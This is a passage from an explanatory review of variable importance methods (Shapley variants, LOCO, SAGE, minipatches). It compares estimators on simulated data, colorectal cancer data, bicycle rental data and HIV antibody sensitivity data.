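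Grouping inputs does not help when the groups are correlated with each other. Van de Wiel and colleagues describe this problem in cancer research, where genes often add little to a model that already contains clinical variables. Their data cover 845 patients with colorectal cancer, and the clinical variables include tumour stage. If genes influence the outcome partly through tumour stage, a model that includes stage already captures part of their effect. A small gain in prediction therefore doesn't show that the genes are irrelevant to the disease, although they may still not be worth measuring for prediction.

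van de Wiel and colleagues propose asymmetric Shapley values, which use only the orders that respect a known direction of influence. If genes G affect the stage D, and a third input C has no fixed position, the three allowed orders are GDC, GCD and CGD. In the running example, let X2 be the genes and X1 the stage. The only allowed order puts X2 first, so the genes get 0.36 and the stage gets the remaining 0.64. The ordinary Shapley value gives the genes 0.18 and intrinsic importance gives them 0.

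The result depends on the assumed causal direction. If the analyst reversed it, the stage would get an importance of 1 and the genes 0, and the joint distribution of the inputs and the outcome could not show which direction was right. It is biologically plausible that genes affect tumour stage. But when two laboratory tests reflect the same illness, neither causes the other, so the analyst has no such reason to put one first.

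## Comparisons on simulated and real data

To test an importance measure, researchers need data for which they know the right answer, which depends on how importance is defined. They can calculate it in a simulation because they write the formula for the outcome. With real data, they have at best a plausible answer, such as the part of a virus where an antibody binds.

### Tabular foundation models and boosted trees

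Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated data to compare how well six learners recover population importance. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 are tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that use the training cases as context for each prediction without fitting parameters to the data set. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are boosted-tree methods, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The elastic net is the only linear learner.

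The study used 50 simulated data sets for each of 48 scenarios. Each data set had 200 or 1,000 cases and 10 or 50 normally distributed inputs. The outcome was a linear function, a threshold function (flat, then rising), a mixture of curves, or a sum of products of inputs, and the noise variance was a quarter of the signal variance. In every scenario, 60 percent of the inputs were useless and independent of everything else. The others came in pairs with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. Some pairs were redundant, meaning that both inputs affected the outcome through their average. Other pairs consisted of a useful input and its proxy.

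Formulas for normal variables give the correct importances exactly. The table shows these importances, in squared-error units, for the linear outcome with ten inputs and a correlation of 0.9.

| Input | Predictive power alone | Intrinsic importance | Population Shapley importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member of the redundant pair | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Useful input with a proxy | 1 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
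| Its proxy | 0.81 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Each useless input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A score of 0.05 for a redundant input is thus correct under one definition of importance and far too low under another. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen therefore used a different estimator for each definition: single-input models for an input's predictive power on its own, LOCO for intrinsic importance, and conditional SAGE for population Shapley importance.

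They judged the estimates in three ways. For support, they took as many top-scoring inputs as there were truly important ones and computed the F1 score, which here equals the share of important inputs found. For rank, they computed the Spearman correlation between the estimated and true rankings, leaving out the useless inputs. For magnitude, they rescaled both sets of scores so their absolute values summed to 1 and took the root mean squared difference. The table gives averages for LOCO.

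| Learner | F1, linear | F1, curves | F1, products | Rank, products | Magnitude error, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.977 | 0.896 | 0.819 | 0.734 | 0.027 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.985 | 0.912 | 0.815 | 0.755 | 0.028 |
| XGBoost | 0.939 | 0.903 | 0.789 | 0.651 | 0.058 |
| LightGBM | 0.954 | 0.907 | 0.805 | 0.683 | 0.054 |
| CatBoost | 0.950 | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.710 | 0.044 |
| Elastic net | 0.995 | 0.517 | 0.365 | −0.079 | 0.214 |

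The foundation models ranked the inputs better than any of the boosted trees for all four kinds of outcome, and their magnitude errors were smaller. They were not consistently better at finding the important inputs.

The elastic net did best when the outcome was linear and kept up with the other learners on the threshold outcome, with an F1 of 0.973, but it did poorly on curves and products because its model was misspecified for them. With products of inputs, its F1 was 0.365. Picking inputs at random would score about 0.35, because important inputs made up 30 percent of those evaluated in most scenarios and 50 percent in the rest. With curves, its F1 was higher, at 0.517, because some of the curves, unlike the squares and absolute values, have an overall upward slope that a straight line can pick up.

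### An exception and a possible handicap

Boosted trees did better in one of the hardest scenarios, which had products of inputs, 1,000 cases, 50 inputs and a correlation of 0.9. Their average F1 for intrinsic importance was 0.75, compared with about 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2. Ten of the 15 important inputs belonged to redundant pairs. By the study's formulas, the intrinsic importance of each of these ten is only about 1 percent of the variance that all the inputs explain together. F1 counts all important inputs equally, so the scenario mostly tests whether a learner can detect very small effects.

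The foundation models had their largest advantage in estimating the predictive power of each input alone. With curves, their F1 scores were 0.942 and 0.912, compared with 0.774 to 0.845 for the boosted trees. The foundation models' magnitude errors were 0.014 and 0.019, and the boosted trees' were 0.053 to 0.098.

Part of this advantage may come from how the study refitted the boosted trees. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen chose the number of trees and other settings once, for the model with all the inputs, and reused them in every refit. The foundation models had no tuned settings to carry over. A number of trees that suits 50 inputs can badly overfit a single one. For example, no input alone predicts the outcomes made of products, so every correct value is zero. But the absolute values of XGBoost's estimates for these outcomes added up to 6.5 times the variance of Y on average, compared with 1.7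 for CatBoost and 0.07 for TabPFN-3.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen warn that reusing the settings may have affected the LOCO results as well. The effect is probably smaller there, because LOCO removes only one input and leaves the prediction problem much the same. The computing budget also limited TabPFN-3 to an ensemble of four members instead of the usual eight, though a check suggested that this made little difference.

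For population Shapley importance, the boosted trees and foundation models performed about equally well. With curves, the rank correlations were 0.803 and 0.812 for the foundation models and 0.788 to 0.816 for the boosted trees. These differences are too small to interpret because the typical standard error within a scenario was 0.026. The comparison covered only the scenarios with ten inputs because SAGE was too slow for 50.

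Better prediction did not always lead to better importance estimates. On data with products of inputs, TabPFN-3's mean squared error exceeded the noise variance by 22 percent of the variance of Y, and CatBoost's exceeded it by 40 percent. LOCO still identified slightly more of the important inputs with CatBoost than with TabPFN-3.

The study used information that analysts lack. The F1 score relied on the true number of important inputs, and SAGE drew missing inputs from their true conditional distribution. All the inputs were normally distributed, so the results may not carry over to data with categories or missing values.

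### Can an accurate model explain the data badly?

De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024) argued in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* that even a highly accurate model can be a poor guide to the process that generated the data. In their example, the outcome is Y = X1 + X2 + noise, and a third input, X3, nearly equals X1 + X2. X3 correlates most strongly with Y, so boosted trees split on it first, although the best predictor needs only X1 and X2.

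The example needs a correction because the paper's formula for X3 includes the same noise term as Y. X3 would reveal the noise, so a predictor that used it could do much better than one limited to X1 and X2. The argument works if X3 has its own independent noise.

De Marchi and colleagues also assume that a model can use an unnecessary input and still reach the lowest possible error. Under squared error, as explained earlier, this can happen only if inputs duplicate each other. The problem they describe therefore arises in models that are less accurate than the best predictor, as most models fitted to real data are.

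Their remedy measures an input's contribution to many strong models:

1. Draw many random subsets of the inputs, each with at least two members.
2. For each subset, cross-validate a model with all its members, then refit it without each member in turn and record how much worse it predicts.
3. Keep the subsets whose full models predict best. The paper's tests keep the top 25 percent.
4. Average each input's contribution over these subsets.

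In the running example, the only possible subset contains both inputs, so X1 scores 0.64 and X2 scores 0, the same as their intrinsic importances. These scores add up to 0.64, whereas Shapley values would add up to the total explained variance of 1, so the method's name is misleading. Adding a useless input N creates another strong subset, X1 and N, in which X1 contributes 1. This raises the average for X1 above 0.64, while X2 still scores 0.

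De Marchi and colleagues tested the method on six simulated data sets, using boosted trees as the learner. For three data sets with strongly correlated inputs, they measured the angle between the estimated importances and the correct ones. An angle of 0 means the proportions are the same, and a right angle (1.57 radians) means the two have nothing in common. For the other three, they report a share of the total importance, where higher is better. The text describes it as the share given to unnecessary inputs, but it must be the share given to necessary ones. The table leaves out one data set on which every method scored at least 0.99.

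| Method | Angle, simple correlation | Angle, several correlated inputs | Angle, many inputs | Share, mediation | Share, noisy polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost's own score | 1.49 | 0.54 | 1.56 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| SHAP | 1.03 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Average over good models | 0.97 | 0.46 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| LOCO | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Marginal Surplus | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

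In the mediation data, where some inputs affect the outcome only through others, SHAP assigned 30 percent of the importance to inputs that are not in the outcome's formula. This supports the warning against reading SHAP scores as facts about the process that generated the data, though SHAP may still have described the fitted model correctly. The results tables do not report how accurately the models predicted, so the study is weak evidence about highly accurate models.

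The angles also depend on which importances count as correct. In the running example, the intrinsic importances are 0.64 and 0, and the population Shapley values are 0.82 and 0.18. The angle between these two correct answers is 0.22, larger than LOCO's angle of 0.12 in the first column. A method can therefore rank low because it estimates a different quantity, even if it estimates that quantity well. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen avoided this problem by giving each estimator its own target.

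De Marchi and colleagues then split four public data sets in half and measured the angle between the importances from the two halves, where a smaller angle means greater consistency. The angle averaged 0.52 for their method and 0.72 for LOCO, although LOCO was slightly more consistent on one data set. They point out that a method can give consistent importances that are wrong.

### Do learners ignore useless inputs?

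Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested their view that learners come to ignore useless inputs on eight kinds of simulated data. These included linear and curved relationships, interactions, yes-or-no outcomes and up to 100 inputs. In all but one, they varied the correlation between neighbouring inputs from 0.3 to 0.9. For numerical outcomes, they tried twelve standard learners, the Super Learner and, where computing time allowed, a version of TabICL. Useless inputs received almost no permutation importance. At high correlations, neural networks and nearest-neighbour methods sometimes gave them a small positive score, but well below the scores of the useful inputs.

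A simulation by Ewald and colleagues had given the opposite result. It had two nearly identical useless inputs, and the fitted linear regression included 0.36 times one minus 0.36 times the other. The two terms almost cancel for every real case, so they barely affect the predictions. Shuffling one input stops them from cancelling and raises the error by about 0.26 times that input's variance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this an estimation problem, because the best predictor uses neither input. They are right about the population value, but an analyst has only the fitted regression, and in this example the problem can't be detected from its accuracy.

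### Twelve measures on the same data

Their main simulation compares twelve importance measures with gradient boosting as the learner. It has 5,000 cases and ten normal inputs, here called Z0 to Z9, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours that fades with distance. The outcome is

Y = Z0 + 2 × Z1 − Z4² + Z7 × Z8

Z2 does not appear in the formula, so its intrinsic importance is 0. But it is correlated with Z1, so it can explain about 23 percent of the variance of Y on its own. Measures that count proxies as important should therefore give inputs like Z2 a positive score, while measures that satisfy the minimal axiom should not.

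The results matched this prediction. Conditional SAGE and two measures of how well an input predicts on its own gave a useless input positive importance, while the other nine measures gave it about zero. Six of those nine estimate intrinsic importance by refitting the model, redrawing the input or averaging over it, and they also gave similar values for a useful input. The pattern held from 100 to 5,000 cases.

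Refitting gave more variable importance estimates than redrawing the input, and the sample-split version of LOCO varied most. Random forests predicted less accurately than boosting, but their importance scores varied less. Models with a single input sometimes gave useful inputs negative importance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues suspect misspecification, but overfitting is another possible cause, as with the boosted trees in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's study.

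The measures showed the same split on the bicycle rental data, where one of the inputs is the year. The year had positive importance under the three measures that assign importance to proxies, and importance near zero under the other nine. Repeating the analysis with a random forest, a neural network and a support vector regression did not change this. The year behaves like a proxy in that it predicts rentals on its own but adds little to the other inputs.

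Most of the measures evaluate the same fitted model, so the nine scores near zero are not independent evidence. If the model failed to capture a real contribution of the year, all of these measures could give the year a low score. The artificial useless input mentioned earlier does not rule this out, because it shows only that the measures can give a low score to a useless input, not that the year is useless.

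### An antibody against HIV

In the HIV data described earlier, which cover 611 laboratory viruses, Williamson and colleagues found that only the positions where the antibody VRC01 binds to the envelope protein had clearly significant importance when all the other features were also available.

Zhao and Williamson returned to these viruses to compare estimated intrinsic importance with minipatch LOCO. They used about 800 sequence features in 14 overlapping groups to predict whether a virus was sensitive to the antibody. Both methods used a lasso logistic regression and measured importance as the change in mean squared error. For minipatch LOCO, they fitted 2,000 regressions, each on 95 percent of the viruses and five of the 14 groups.

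Both methods ranked the same three groups among the most important: the positions where VRC01 binds, the positions where the virus attaches to CD4 (a receptor on human cells), and positions on the exposed surface of the protein. Biologists had expected the first two groups to matter. The importance of the exposed surface was less obvious but plausible, since an antibody has to reach its target.

Minipatch LOCO gave a relatively large importance to a group of positions linked to glycosylation, the attachment of sugars that can affect VRC01, while the intrinsic estimate for this group did not stand out. Minipatch LOCO also had narrower 90 percent intervals, and more of them excluded zero.

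### Why agreement does not settle the matter

Agreement on the three leading groups does not prove either method right, because their errors can have a common source. A lasso regression without interaction terms would miss positions that matter only in combination, whether the analyst refits it or averages it over minipatches. Both analyses also used the same 611 viruses, so a chance association in this sample could raise a group's score in both. The biological expectations are more independent evidence that binding positions matter, but they cannot be used to check the size of the scores.

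Overlap between groups can also produce agreement. Minipatch LOCO estimates the predictions without a group using only regressions that contain none of the group's features. If two groups share even one feature, a regression that includes one group cannot be used to estimate the predictions without the other, so the score for either group reflects the loss of both.

Zhao and Williamson's grouped simulation has 2,000 cases, 800 independent features and 14 groups, and all the useful features are shared among groups 1, 2 and 3. Minipatch LOCO and the intrinsic method both identified these three groups in every one of 500 simulated data sets, but they differed on how much predictive power would be lost by removing each group. Because every pair of the three groups shares features, minipatch LOCO used the same regressions for all three and gave each the same average score, 0.0801. The intrinsic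 method removed only one group's features at a time, and its estimates were between 0.052 and 0.054.

Sampling five of 14 groups also favours features that belong to several groups. A feature in one group appears in 36 percent of the regressions, and a feature in three groups appears in 77 percent. By the earlier formula for minipatches with linear regression, the measured importance would be about 59 percent of the intrinsic importance for the first feature and 95 percent for the second. The formula is only a rough guide for lasso logistic regression, but it shows that the group definitions can influence the ranking.

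In the HIV data, the positions where VRC01 binds probably overlap with those where the virus attaches to CD4, so the high scores of these two groups may partly reflect the same few positions. Overlap with a strong group could also explain the high score for glycosylation. Zhao and Williamson suggest that the glycosylation features may carry information that overlaps with or complements that of other groups, and they advise caution about the difference.

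The two methods differed more when Zhao and Williamson scored single features within the VRC01 binding group. Features at positions 463, 465 and 466 were in the top 20 for both methods, sometimes in slightly different forms. Minipatch LOCO gave many features small positive scores with narrow intervals, whereas the intrinsic estimates had wider intervals that often included zero. Neighbouring features carry much of the same information, so each has little intrinsic importance. A sample of 611 viruses is too small to estimate such small values precisely.
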